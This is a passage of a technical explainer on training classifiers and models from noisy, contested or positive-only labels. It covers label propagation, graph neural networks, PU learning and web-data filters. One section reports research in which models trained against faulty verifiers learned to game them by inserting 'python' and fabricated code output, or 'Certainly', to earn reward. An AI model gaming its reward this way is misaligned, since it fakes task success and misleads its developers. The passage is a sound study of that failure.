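| Share of labels wrong | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

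At a 31% error rate, the length rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction, while random flips at the same rate left the direction intact. The damage depends on the size of the errors and their direction relative to the gold update, as well as on how closely they line up. The errors of an off-the-shelf reward model lined up better than those of the length rule at 20%, yet the reward model's cosine was 0.98.

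### Where the cancellation stops

Most of these measurements compare single updates. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs per reward and at most 26 steps in the main runs. Gold labels still led to a larger improvement than votes. On 500 maths problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps with votes, and to 84.5% with gold labels. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap at step 10.

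Errors that cancel within a batch can still add up over time. Across nine steps, the errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Longer majority-vote runs in other studies have collapsed. Old labels also worked worse than new ones. At step 20, the original, untrained model's votes were correct on 33% of problems and the current model's on 35%, but the old votes delivered 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current votes.

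Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on 12,769 maths problems whose "reference" answers were mistakes the same model had made. It scored 9% lower on a set of 500 problems than it did after training on correct answers. Earlier work with this data had reported much less harm, but about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work were right.

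The two results are compatible. Zhu and Kang's labels were fixed and all wrong, and the model trained on them three times. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the model voted again at each step, and correct votes on other problems could outweigh the wrong ones. The researchers expect voting to fail when training returns to the same problems until the errors accumulate. Zhu and Kang also found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose from 10%.

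Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested shared errors by training models to do decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. One faulty verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

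Training could collapse even when few early responses contained the trigger, so the initial error rate was a poor predictor of collapse. The direction of the error also mattered. A verifier that rejected correct answers in one format only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another format.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. It adds that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, by 0.2 to 30.7 points in one study. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more reassuring, but its controlled experiments draw new errors each time a problem comes up, so they leave out persistent blind spots.

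### Correcting for a known error rate

A company that knows its flip rates can undo their average effect by rearranging the formula to get *p* = (noisy probability − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). Natarajan and colleagues build a similar correction into training by changing the penalty for each prediction. For the company that misses 40% of frauds, when the label is "fraud", the penalty is 1.67 for predicting "genuine" and −0.67 for predicting "fraud". When the label is "genuine", the usual penalties of 0 and 1 apply.

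A true fraud has the right label 60% of the time. The average penalty is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 for predicting "genuine" and 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1 = 0 for predicting "fraud", the same as with correct labels. The method also worked fairly well when the researchers gave it somewhat inaccurate flip rates, but the flips in their test data were random within each class.

Companies rarely know these rates, so researchers estimate them from the noisy labels. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that the most common approach relies on anchor points, which are cases certain to belong to a class. If an account is certainly a fraud, its chance of having the label "fraud" is exactly 1 − *a*. The algorithm has no list of such accounts, so it picks the one with the highest predicted chance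 of that label. Their method uses a group of high-scoring cases instead of one, which makes the estimate more stable. The method assumes that flip rates depend only on the class, and if no cases are certain, its error guarantee still includes a bias that more data can't remove.

Contested seeds can break both assumptions. Suppose the fraud team marks every account with a forwarding address as fraud. Because these accounts have a 100% chance of being labelled fraud, the algorithm may treat them as certain frauds and estimate that the team never misses one. If another group is always labelled genuine, the algorithm will also estimate that genuine accounts are never mislabelled. It would then estimate that there is no label noise, based partly on the group with the most wrong labels.

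Disagreement between analysts doesn't supply the missing rate, because two analysts who are both suspicious of forwarding addresses will agree on every one. There is also no obvious anchor point for a dispute such as whether a nephew's purchases count as fraud or as a family quarrel.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate flip rates did substantially worse when errors depended on the image than when they were random. Zhu and Kang also tested feature-dependent errors, and one correction method failed to make up for them even when given the true error rate. They then studied human errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries, correcting 372 of 600 examples. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than those trained on the originals. Models trained on the originals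 with the same correction method were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the corrected examples.

Corrections are more likely to work when someone measures the errors independently. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a verifier's rejections to a second model to estimate how many correct answers the verifier rejects. When the rejections depended on the answer's format, the method raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2.

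If the payments company checked 300 random accounts against reference labels, it would expect to find about 16 wrong labels, all among the 30 or so accounts with forwarding addresses. Correcting for these errors with a single flip rate for all genuine accounts would lower the group's estimated fraud rate from 64% to only about 62%. The same formula gives the true figure of 10% if the company uses the group's own flip rate of 60%, but it would have to think of checking accounts with forwarding addresses separately.

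## Spreading labels across a graph

Label propagation, the best-known graph algorithm for extending labels, comes from Zhu and Ghahramani's *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation* (2002). It needs only the seed labels and a measure of how similar accounts are, and it doesn't learn what fraud looks like. A short formula gives the exact effect of every seed on every other account.

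### How the algorithm works

The payments company first builds a similarity graph, with a node for each account and a line between any two accounts that share details such as an address. Each line has a weight, which is larger when the two accounts are more alike.

Next, the company gives each seed a score of 1 if its label is "fraud" and 0 if its label is "genuine". All other accounts start at 0. In every round, each unlabelled account takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, while the seeds keep their original scores, which is called clamping. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing, and the company then treats every account that scores above 0.5 as fraud.

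Suppose six accounts form a line, with a fraud seed at the left end and a genuine seed at the right. After one round, the account next to the fraud seed scores 0.5 and the other three inner accounts score 0. After three rounds, the inner scores are 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. They settle at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each the average of its two neighbours' scores. The company labels the first two inner accounts as fraud and the last two as genuine.

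If the team had mislabelled the genuine seed as fraud, both ends would be fixed at 1 and all four inner scores would rise to 1. This one wrong seed would cause two genuine accounts to be classified as fraud. It would also hide borderline cases, because an account that would have scored 0.6 would score 1 instead.

The final scores can also come from a formula, without any rounds. Let *P*<sub>ij</sub> be the weight of the line between accounts *i* and *j*, divided by the total weight of *i*'s lines. *P*<sub>UU</sub> holds these values between pairs of unlabelled accounts, and *P*<sub>UL</sub> holds them from unlabelled accounts to seeds. Once the scores are stable, every unlabelled account equals the average of its neighbours, so *f*<sub>U</sub> = *P*<sub>UU</sub>*f*<sub>U</sub> + *P*<sub>UL</sub>*y*<sub>L</sub>, where *f*<sub>U</sub> is the list of unlabelled scores and *y*<sub>L</sub> the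 list of seed labels. Rearranging this gives

*f*<sub>U</sub> = (*I* − *P*<sub>UU</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*P*<sub>UL</sub>*y*<sub>L</sub>

where *I* is the identity matrix. The formula works as long as some path connects every account to a seed. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, developed this form of the method.

The formula also describes a random walk. The walk starts at an unlabelled account, moves repeatedly to a randomly chosen neighbour (heavier lines are more likely), and stops at the first seed it reaches. The account's score is the probability that this seed is a fraud seed. For example, a walk from the second inner account in the line reaches the fraud seed first 60% of the time.

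### How far one wrong seed reaches

The same probabilities measure each seed's influence. If a walk from an account has a 30% chance of stopping at a particular seed, then changing that seed from "genuine" to "fraud" raises that account's score by 0.3. A seed's total influence is the sum of these probabilities over all the unlabelled accounts. In the line of six, each seed has an influence of 2.

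Influence can be much more uneven than that. Suppose a genuine seed, the hub, has lines to ten genuine accounts. The only other lines in the graph run from one of those ten to an eleventh account, and from the eleventh to a second genuine seed, the remote seed. The hub has an influence of 10 and the remote seed has an influence of 1. If the team mislabels the hub as fraud, all ten neighbours score at least 0.67 and the company flags them. If it mislabels the remote seed instead, only the eleventh account scores over 0.5.

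A remote seed can still cause many errors if no other seed reaches the same accounts. If a group of 50 accounts contains one seed and has no links to the rest of the graph, that seed determines all 50 labels.

When several seeds are wrong, their effects add up. Averaged over many possible draws of the errors, random flips move an account's score towards 0.5 but leave it on the same side of 0.5, as they do in any classifier. An account's actual score depends on only one draw, however, so the number of seeds that influence it matters.

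An account whose walks are equally likely to stop at any of 25 seeds, 5 of them frauds, has a correct score of 0.2. If 20% of seed labels flip at random, its average score rises to 0.32, and the score has only about a 1.5% chance of crossing 0.5. An account whose walks always stop at the same seed has a 20% chance of getting the wrong label.

Shared errors don't cancel in this way, and a graph tends to put them next to each other. Suppose the 25 seeds all use the same parcel-forwarding address, and the team marks 60% of the genuine ones as fraud. On average, 17 of the 25 seeds now have the label "fraud", so the account scores 0.68. The shared address both prompted the team's mistake and connected these accounts in the graph.

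### Letting neighbours overrule a seed

With hard clamping, the algorithm can never correct a seed. Local and Global Consistency, a softer method from 2004, applies the averaging to seeds too. Fraud seeds start at +1, genuine seeds at −1 and other accounts at 0. In each round, an account's new score is *α* times a normalised sum of its neighbours' scores, plus (1 − *α*) times its own starting score. When every account has the same number of equally weighted lines, the normalised sum is the average of the neighbours' scores.

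Suppose five seeds are all connected to one another, and the team has wrongly marked one of them as fraud. With *α* at 0.9, that seed's score settles at −0.47, so its four genuine neighbours flip its label to genuine. With *α* at 0.1, its score settles at 0.80 and it stays labelled as fraud. But the method can't detect which label is wrong. If the team had mislabelled four of the five accounts, the same calculation with *α* at 0.9 would flip the one correct label.

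De Aquino Afonso and Berton compared the two approaches on 1,500 artificial images of the digit 1, which the algorithms had to sort into two classes. The table shows how much accuracy each method lost when 20% of the seed labels were wrong.

| Method | Loss with 150 seeds | Loss with 15 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard clamping | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Soft clamping, *α* = 0.9 | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| Soft clamping, *α* = 0.1 | 14.4% | 16.1% |

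Soft clamping helped only when there were very few seeds, and only with a high *α*. A low *α* did worst in both columns, probably because it stops labels from spreading far, so each image depends on a few nearby seeds. Another method in the comparison, which adjusts the seed labels as it runs, lost just 0.9% with 150 seeds, but its results with 15 varied so much that the researchers left them out.

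### Distance and scarcity

Labels become less reliable further from the seeds, even when every seed is labeled correctly. If the first three accounts in the line of six are frauds, an account's score differs from its true label by 0.2 one step from a seed and by 0.4 two steps away.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, prove an upper bound on this gap. The bound depends partly on how many lines join accounts from different classes, and it is zero if there are none. It also depends on the ratio, at each distance from the seeds, of the weight of the lines leading outwards to the weight of the lines leading back. If these ratios are below 1, problems far from the seeds have an exponentially small effect on accounts closer in. If they are above 1, the effect can be exponentially large. The bound also adds a term for every step away from the seeds.

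The proof assumes that the seeds have no errors, so the bound does not cover contested seeds. If the genuine seed in the line is mislabelled, the average gap becomes 0.5 at both distances, because the scores are perfect on one side and completely wrong on the other. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Propagate Reliably on Noisy Affinity Graphs*, try to limit errors by extending labels through the most confident predictions first, since one bad prediction can cause errors in later ones. But their method treats every seed as confident from the start, so it would not delay spreading a wrong seed's label.

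With very few seeds, hard clamping can do little better than guessing. *Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was about 95% accurate with 16 seeds for each of the ten digits, but about 16% accurate with one seed for each, when guessing would get 10%.

This happens because, when seeds are scarce, a random walk takes so long to reach one that its starting point hardly affects which seed it reaches. Every account then gets nearly the same score, an average of the seed labels weighted by the total weight of each seed's lines. If a fraud seed has 30 lines and a genuine seed has 10, almost every account will score about 0.75 and the company will flag nearly all of them. If the team mislabeled the better-connected seed, that one mistake determines almost every account's label. Soft clamping performs about as badly when seeds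 are scarce.

The small differences between the scores still contain useful information. When Calder and colleagues subtracted the common average before choosing a digit, accuracy with one seed per digit rose from 16% to 85.9%. Their method, Poisson learning, builds this correction in. It sends random walks out from the seeds and records where they go, minus the average that every long walk approaches, so only the early steps count. Poisson learning corrects the shift caused by having few seeds, but it doesn't check whether their labels are correct. Each seed still pushes nearby scores toward its own label, and with one seed per class there is no second seed to offset a wrong label.

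### Tests with flipped seeds

The method that works best with clean seeds may not be the best with noisy ones. Cheung, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Graph Classifier Learning with Negative Edge Weights*, compared methods for classifying photographs of faces as male or female. In each of 100 trials, they sampled 400 photographs, used 70% of them as seeds and flipped some seed labels at random.

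| Method | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with the adjacency matrix | 1.25% | 5.01% | 7.94% | 15.39% |
| Graph with positive weights only | 13.15% | 13.62% | 14.38% | 16.54% |
| The researchers' hybrid | 1.71% | 3.02% | 4.22% | 7.71% |

The figures are error rates. The first method made the fewest errors with clean labels, but when a fifth of the seeds were wrong, its error rate was 12 times as high and it had lost most of its advantage over the simple positive graph. The hybrid, which adds negative weights between photographs that should have different labels, held up much better. Its advantage was smaller on recordings of speech sounds, where its error rate at 20% noise was 19.15%, compared with 20.67% for adjacency smoothing.

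These trials had 280 seeds, so a shortage of seeds did not cause the damage. One possible cause is that the graphs linked each photograph to its three nearest neighbours. If all three are seeds that truly belong to the photograph's class and 20% of labels are flipped, the majority label is wrong about 10% of the time.

Cheung and colleagues also let the hybrid leave its least certain cases unlabelled. With about 9% of photographs left out this way, its error rate at 20% noise fell to 4.18%. This is an easy safeguard against random errors, but it would do little about a mislabelled seed that gives all its neighbours a score of 1.

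### Guilt by association

Security teams use graph methods to find fake accounts, malware, fraudulent reviews and malicious websites. The reasoning is guilt by association: an account with many links to known fakes is probably fake. *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2018) lists about 30 such methods. The security company Symantec has used one to detect malware, and Tuenti used them to detect fake accounts when it was Spain's largest social network.

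The method fails when links cross between the classes, as they often do on networks where people follow strangers. When a genuine user accepts a request from a fake account, the two become linked, and most of the listed methods weight that link the same as one between old friends. If the seeds were entries in a gang database, an unsupported entry could raise the scores of the listed person's relatives and classmates in the same way.

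Wang, Jia and Gong's method adjusts the link weights as it runs, lowering them between accounts that seem to belong to different classes. They tested it on a Twitter graph with 42 million users, flipping up to half of the seed labels at random. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account ranks above a randomly chosen genuine one. The method tolerated flips in up to 20% of the seed labels when links had no direction, and up to 30% when the graph recorded who followed whom. Even with clean seeds, its AUC on the directed graph was only 0.78, while random guessing would score 0.5.

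Methods that start from seeds of only one class, such as known genuine users, tolerated less noise. Both methods Tuenti used are of this type. The test flipped labels at random, and the researchers leave open what an attacker could do by choosing which labels to corrupt. The influence calculation suggests that an attacker could do more damage by targeting hubs, where one flip can have more effect than many flips at the graph's periphery.

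The researchers also ranked 3.5 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, starting from 1,980 labelled accounts. They inspected 1,000 accounts drawn at random from the 100,000 most suspicious and judged 94.9% fake and 4.3% genuine, which suggests that about 4,300 of the 100,000 were genuine users. The "fake" total includes the 8.7% of accounts that had been compromised, whose original owners might well contest that label.

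### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network also uses lines between similar cases, but it mainly passes each case's features along them. It combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and learns from the seeds how to turn the result into a label. Because it applies what it learns to every node, wrong seeds affect labels across the whole graph as well as those nearby.

*PaSta* (2026) says graph neural networks tend to spread and amplify label errors. In *NoisyGL*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that the graph can also help, because correct neighbours can outweigh a wrong label. They tested 17 methods for coping with label errors on eight datasets and found that errors spread most in sparse graphs and that no method did well on all eight datasets.

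The kind of error again matters more than the number of errors. In *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, Kumar and Hemachandra (2026) trained a standard network on Cora, a graph of research papers in seven subjects linked by citations. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was about 85% or 86% regardless of the kind of error. When 40% were wrong, accuracy was 81.3% if each wrong label was a random other subject, but 63.1% if all the mislabeled papers in a subject got the same wrong label.

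Their analysis of neighbourhoods shows why. If a paper's neighbours all belong to one subject and 40% of labels change at random, about 60% of the neighbours keep the right label and each of the six wrong subjects gets under 7%. If the changed labels all go to one subject, the split is 60 to 40, and a small chance variation is enough for the wrong subject to win.

Kumar and Hemachandra use neighbourhoods to find wrong labels as well. Their method, LENS, removes a node and treats its label as suspect if the mix of labels around its neighbours becomes more uniform. With 40% random errors on Cora, one version caught 954 of 1,050 wrong labels, but it also flagged 599 correct ones, mostly papers whose neighbours belonged to several subjects. About 8% of the labels it accepted were wrong. When the errors all went to one subject, 32.5% of the accepted labels were wrong, but training on them raised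 accuracy from 63.1% to about 71%.

This kind of screening depends on errors making a neighbourhood look more mixed. The researchers prove that random errors do so on average, but note that errors that depend on the node or its class can have the opposite effect. If the fraud team marks every account at a forwarding address as fraud, the neighbourhood looks perfectly consistent and LENS has no basis for flagging any of those labels. If just one of the accounts were correctly labelled "genuine", that label would look like the mistake.

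Kim, Kang and colleagues (*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, 2025) tested more realistic errors by asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the nodes. For example, it labelled *Islam: A Concise Introduction* as a book about the Middle East when the correct category was "World". The researchers then made the same number of errors in other ways and compared the accuracy of a network called GraphSAGE under each kind of error.

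| Dataset | Share of labels wrong | Clean labels | Random errors | Errors to one fixed class | Language model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Cora-ML) | 31% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| History books | 32% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Products | 30% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 65.5% |

On the history books, random errors in almost a third of the labels lowered the network's performance by less than one percentage point, while the language model's errors lowered it by nearly 17. The language model tended to mislabel the same books each time and put them in the same few plausible categories, which gave the network a pattern to learn. On the research papers, however, errors that changed labels to one fixed class did more harm.

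Standard corrections for noisy labels don't solve this. *NoisyGL* found that most of them barely improved on an uncorrected network. The methods that estimate how often each class is mislabelled usually put the error rate near zero, because they had too few labels to learn the pattern. Starting from a network already trained on other graphs doesn't remove the problem either. Zhao, Shi and Dong (2026), in *Towards Robust Adaptation of Graph Foundation Models under Label Noise*, found that retraining the whole network gave better results than retraining a small part of it when the labels were clean, but lost more accuracy when half the labels were wrong.

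With an independent set of labels, a correction method doesn't have to rely only on agreement between neighbours. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) estimates how removing each training node would change the network's errors on a small set of clean nodes. In Kumar and Hemachandra's tests on Cora, with 40% of labels changed to one fixed class, it reached 71.4%, about the same as LENS. Clean labels would be more useful to the payments company, where a whole neighbourhood can share the same wrong label, but only if they didn't come from the same fraud team.

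## Learning from positive examples only

Many datasets label only positive cases. Medical records list diagnosed diseases but rarely the ones a patient doesn't have. A gang database lists suspected members but no confirmed non-members. In positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, a case without a label is either a negative or a positive that nobody has found.

The simplest approach is to treat every unlabelled case as a negative. Bekker and Davis note that this is popular because any standard algorithm can then use the data, although the assumption is obviously false. For example, a patient with undiagnosed diabetes would be labelled as healthy in the training data.

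### Dividing by a constant

Elkan and Noto formalised a more careful approach in 2008. They assumed that positives are labelled completely at random, so every true positive has the same chance *c* of being labelled, whatever its features. The payments company that missed a random 40% of frauds had the same one-sided error. A hospital can correct this error by training an ordinary classifier to predict diagnosis and dividing its scores by *c*. For example, if doctors diagnose 30% of cases and the classifier gives a patient a 6% chance of being diagnosed, the patient has a 20% chance of being ill.

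A hospital that doesn't know *c* can still rank its patients correctly. It can also estimate recall, since the diagnosed patients are a random sample of everyone who is ill. If the classifier flags 80% of the diagnosed patients, it probably flags about 80% of the undiagnosed cases too. Precision is harder to estimate, because a flagged patient without a diagnosis could be healthy or could be ill and undiagnosed.

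Dividing by *c* works only if the original scores are accurate probabilities. For example, dividing a score of 40% by 0.3 gives a 133% chance of illness, which is impossible. Later methods therefore build the correction into training.

### Training without negatives

If doctors find 30% of cases, each diagnosed patient represents about 3.33 people who are ill, of whom 2.33 are somewhere in the unlabelled pool. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, describe a training method that counts each labelled case as 1/*c* positives and subtracts 1/*c* − 1 cases from the negatives. With a constant *c*, the average penalty, or risk, that training tries to minimise is

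*R* = (1/*n*) [ (1/*c*) Σ<sub>lab</sub> *ℓ*<sub>+</sub> + Σ<sub>unl</sub> *ℓ*<sub>−</sub> − (1/*c* − 1) Σ<sub>lab</sub> *ℓ*<sub>−</sub> ]

Here *n* is the number of cases, and the sums run over the labelled and unlabelled ones. The penalty for the model's score is *ℓ*<sub>+</sub> if the case is positive and *ℓ*<sub>−</sub> if it is negative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill and 30 of those 100 have a diagnosis. The formula gives the correct totals of 30 × 3.33 = 100 positives and 970 − 30 × 2.33 = 900 negatives. Like the adjusted penalties of Natarajan and colleagues, the estimator is unbiased, which means that on average it equals the risk with complete labels.

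Subtracting penalties allows a flexible model to get a low estimated risk by memorising the diagnosed patients. Suppose a model gives the 30 diagnosed patients a score of 0.999 and everyone else 0.001. It misses all 70 undiagnosed cases, yet with the usual logarithmic penalty its estimated risk is about −0.48. A model that gives 0.999 to all 100 ill people and 0.001 to the rest has a higher estimated risk, 0.001, so training to minimise estimated risk would favour the first model.

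Kiryo, Niu and colleagues fixed this problem in 2017 with a non-negative estimator. The last two terms of the formula together estimate the total penalty on true negatives. That penalty can't be negative, so their method replaces any negative estimate with zero. Both models in the example then have a risk of almost exactly zero, so memorising no longer gives a model an advantage. The model still has to find the undiagnosed patients through what they have in common with the diagnosed ones, and someone still has to supply *c*.

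### How common is the class?

The class prior is the share of all cases that are positive. Dividing the share of cases with a label by the class prior gives *c*, so either the class prior or *c* can be calculated from the other. But neither can be estimated from the data alone. If 30 of 1,000 people have a diagnosis, there could be 100 ill people of whom doctors find 30%, 30 of whom they find all, or 300 of whom they find a tenth. More records would not help, because all of these possibilities produce the same records.

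Researchers therefore add assumptions about the classes. The strongest that Bekker and Davis list is that positives and negatives never look alike. A weaker one is that some recognisable group consists entirely of positives, so its members can serve as anchor points for estimating *c*. The weakest is that the negative distribution is not a mixture that contains the positive distribution.

According to Bekker and colleagues, all these assumptions lead a method to explain missing labels by as low a *c* as the data allow, rather than by a rare class. This can overstate how common the class is. Suppose 60% of patients in the most frequently diagnosed group have a diagnosis. A method of this kind sets *c* to 0.6, as if every patient in that group were ill. If only 75% of them are, the true *c* is 0.8 and the method overestimates the number of cases by a third.

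Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, compared nine ways of estimating the class prior on 11 datasets. The true priors ranged from about 0.10 to 0.76, and the methods' average errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. They also mention the simpler option of estimating the prior from a small labeled random sample. If 10% of a population is ill, testing 400 people chosen at random would usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of the true rate.

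### When some positives are easier to find

A correct class prior doesn't help if labelling depends on who the person is. For example, two groups may be equally ill, but doctors find half the cases in one group and a tenth in the other.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Diagnosed | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Labelling propensity | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
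| Diagnosis rate | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Rate divided by the average, 0.3 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Rate divided by the group's own propensity | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Dividing by the average makes group A look five times as ill as group B. The overall estimate of 10% is correct, so a random sample of the whole population would confirm it, and the hospital might conclude that its correction had worked. Dividing by any constant leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged, so the ranking is wrong too.

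The usual estimate of recall also fails. A classifier that flags every case in group A and none in group B finds half of all cases, but it finds 50 of the 60 diagnosed patients, so its estimated recall is 83%.

If the hospital knows each group's propensity, dividing by it corrects all of these problems. A hospital with a fixed protocol for testing patients might know these propensities. It can then replace *c* in the training formula with each patient's propensity, so that a diagnosis counts as 2 cases in group A and 10 in group B.

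If the hospital has to estimate the propensities, guessing too low is more dangerous than guessing too high. Group B's 10 diagnoses represent 100 cases. An estimated propensity of 0.2 would count them as 50 cases, but an estimate of 0.02 would count them as 500. These errors depend on the ratio of true to estimated propensity, which also appears in Bekker and colleagues' formula for the bias.

### Estimating the propensities

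If any patient could have any propensity, a missing diagnosis could always mean either good health or poor access to a doctor. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features and the researcher knows which ones. This assumption is reasonable if, for example, the people who assigned the labels never saw the other features.

The researcher can then split the population into groups that share those features and treat the propensity as constant within each group, but must still determine each group's constant. Bekker and Davis (2018) suggest looking in every group for cases that are certainly positive. Their example is classifying web pages as commercial, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial regardless of what the labeller saw.

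In the medical example, a laboratory result that always means the disease could play this role. If half the people with that result in group A have a diagnosis, and a tenth in group B, the propensities are 50% and 10%. But doctors may find clear cases more easily. If they diagnose 40% of the people in group B who have the result, but only 10% of all the group's cases, the hospital would estimate the group's disease rate at 2.5% instead of the true rate of 10%. Bekker and Davis note in their survey that clearer positives are more likely to receive labels in many applications, since diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose.

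Splitting also becomes impractical with many features, since ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 groups. Bekker and her colleagues instead use expectation maximisation to train two models together, one for the disease and one for the propensity. The method first estimates the chance that each undiagnosed person is ill. If the current models give a person a disease probability *p* and a propensity *q*, this chance is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). For a *p* of 10%, it is 5.3% in group A and 9.1% in group B, because a missing diagnosis is weaker evidence of health where doctors miss more cases. The method then retrains both models using these estimates, and repeats both steps.

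The models can fit the data perfectly but uselessly if the propensity model gives everyone a propensity of 1 and the disease model predicts who has a diagnosis. The 2018 paper by Bekker and Davis steers training away from this solution by slightly shrinking the estimated propensities in every round. This biases the estimates toward more undiagnosed cases, and the data can't show how strong that bias should be.

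Bekker and colleagues tested the joint method on eight datasets after artificially hiding labels, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. It did significantly better overall than methods that assume a constant *c*. Treating all unlabelled cases as negative also sometimes beat the constant-*c* methods. Those methods are designed to label the right number of cases as positive, so if they choose the wrong ones they create both false positives and false negatives, whereas treating all unlabelled cases as negative mostly creates false negatives.

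For the joint method, the researchers specified which features had determined the labelling. With contested seeds, people may disagree about which features those were. Statistical tests can sometimes show that labelling wasn't random, but they don't provide the missing propensities.

Newer methods often keep the simpler assumption. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on synthetic datasets so that it can classify a new dataset without further training. The model beat four standard methods on average accuracy across 20 benchmarks. But in all its training datasets the labelled positives were a random sample of the positives, so it was never trained on a group like B.

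### Searching for reliable negatives

Some methods look for unlabelled cases that are almost certainly negative instead of estimating propensities. One version hides some labelled positives in the unlabelled pool as "spies" and trains a classifier with the whole pool labelled negative. The method then treats any unlabelled case that scores below every spy as a reliable negative.

Using spies can turn missed cases into negative examples. If the hospital picks 6 spies at random from its 60 diagnosed patients, there is about a 32% chance that none comes from group B. If the disease looks different in that group, many of its undiagnosed patients could then score below all the spies.

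Further rounds of training can make the mistake worse. In one common design, the classifier trains on the reliable negatives, adds every unlabelled case it classifies as negative, and trains again. An undiagnosed patient who enters the negative set stays there and makes similar patients look healthier. Bekker and Davis's survey describes a safeguard that stops the process if the classifier rejects more than 5% of the labelled positives. This would help group B, which has a sixth of the diagnoses, but if a type of case makes up only 3% of the seeds, the classifier could reject all of those seeds without triggering the safeguard.

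### False positives among the seeds

Standard PU methods assume that every positive label is correct. Contested seeds, such as the unsupported entries in CalGang, often break this assumption.

Correcting for missed positives magnifies these errors. Suppose doctors also diagnose five healthy people in each group. Group A now has 55 diagnoses, and dividing by its propensity of 0.5 gives 110 cases, or 11%. Group B has 15, and dividing by 0.1 gives 150 cases, or 15%. Each mistake adds five times as many cases to the estimate for group B as to the estimate for group A.

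If the false positives are a random sample of the negatives, they leave the ranking within each group intact, as do other errors that depend only on the class. False positives that follow a rule are harder to detect than in ordinary classification, because there are no confirmed negatives to contradict them. Suppose the payments company's fraud team keeps its "fraud" labels and discards its "genuine" ones. Of every 100 accounts with parcel-forwarding addresses, 64 have the label "fraud", although only 10 are frauds. The algorithm assumes that some frauds are hidden among the other 36. If the company sets *c* at 0.8, the correction raises the estimated fraud rate for these accounts from 64% to 80%, further from the true rate of 10%.

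Jain, White and Radivojac (2016) extended class-prior estimation to contaminated positives by treating the labelled set as a mixture of both classes, but this requires also estimating the share of positive labels that are wrong. Rechecking the labels may be easier, because there are few of them. In group B, the hospital would need to re-examine only 15 patients to find the five mistakes, whereas finding the 90 missed cases could mean testing nearly a thousand people.

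### Filtering the web for language models

Developers of large language models use positive examples to choose training text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from automated crawls of the web. Many of the crawled pages are spam, advertising or badly formatted text. To remove them, developers collect a small set of text they consider good, train a classifier to distinguish it from random pages in the crawl, and keep the pages with the highest scores.

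*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose developers used such filters. LLaMA's filter used Wikipedia as its example of good text. Other filters use instruction data (questions or tasks with answers), popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, or pages that a language model has rated as educational.

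The crawl is an unlabelled pool, so some of the pages the classifier learns to reject are good. The positives are also far from a random sample of good writing. A set of short explanations may contain no long essays. Good long essays then have a labelling propensity of zero, and no weighting can restore them. There is also no reference label for "quality", so developers usually judge a filter by training a language model on the text it selects and testing that model on benchmarks.

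Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text that filters had selected using different positive sets. For most of the sets, stricter filtering improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. But with two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the text in the positive set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

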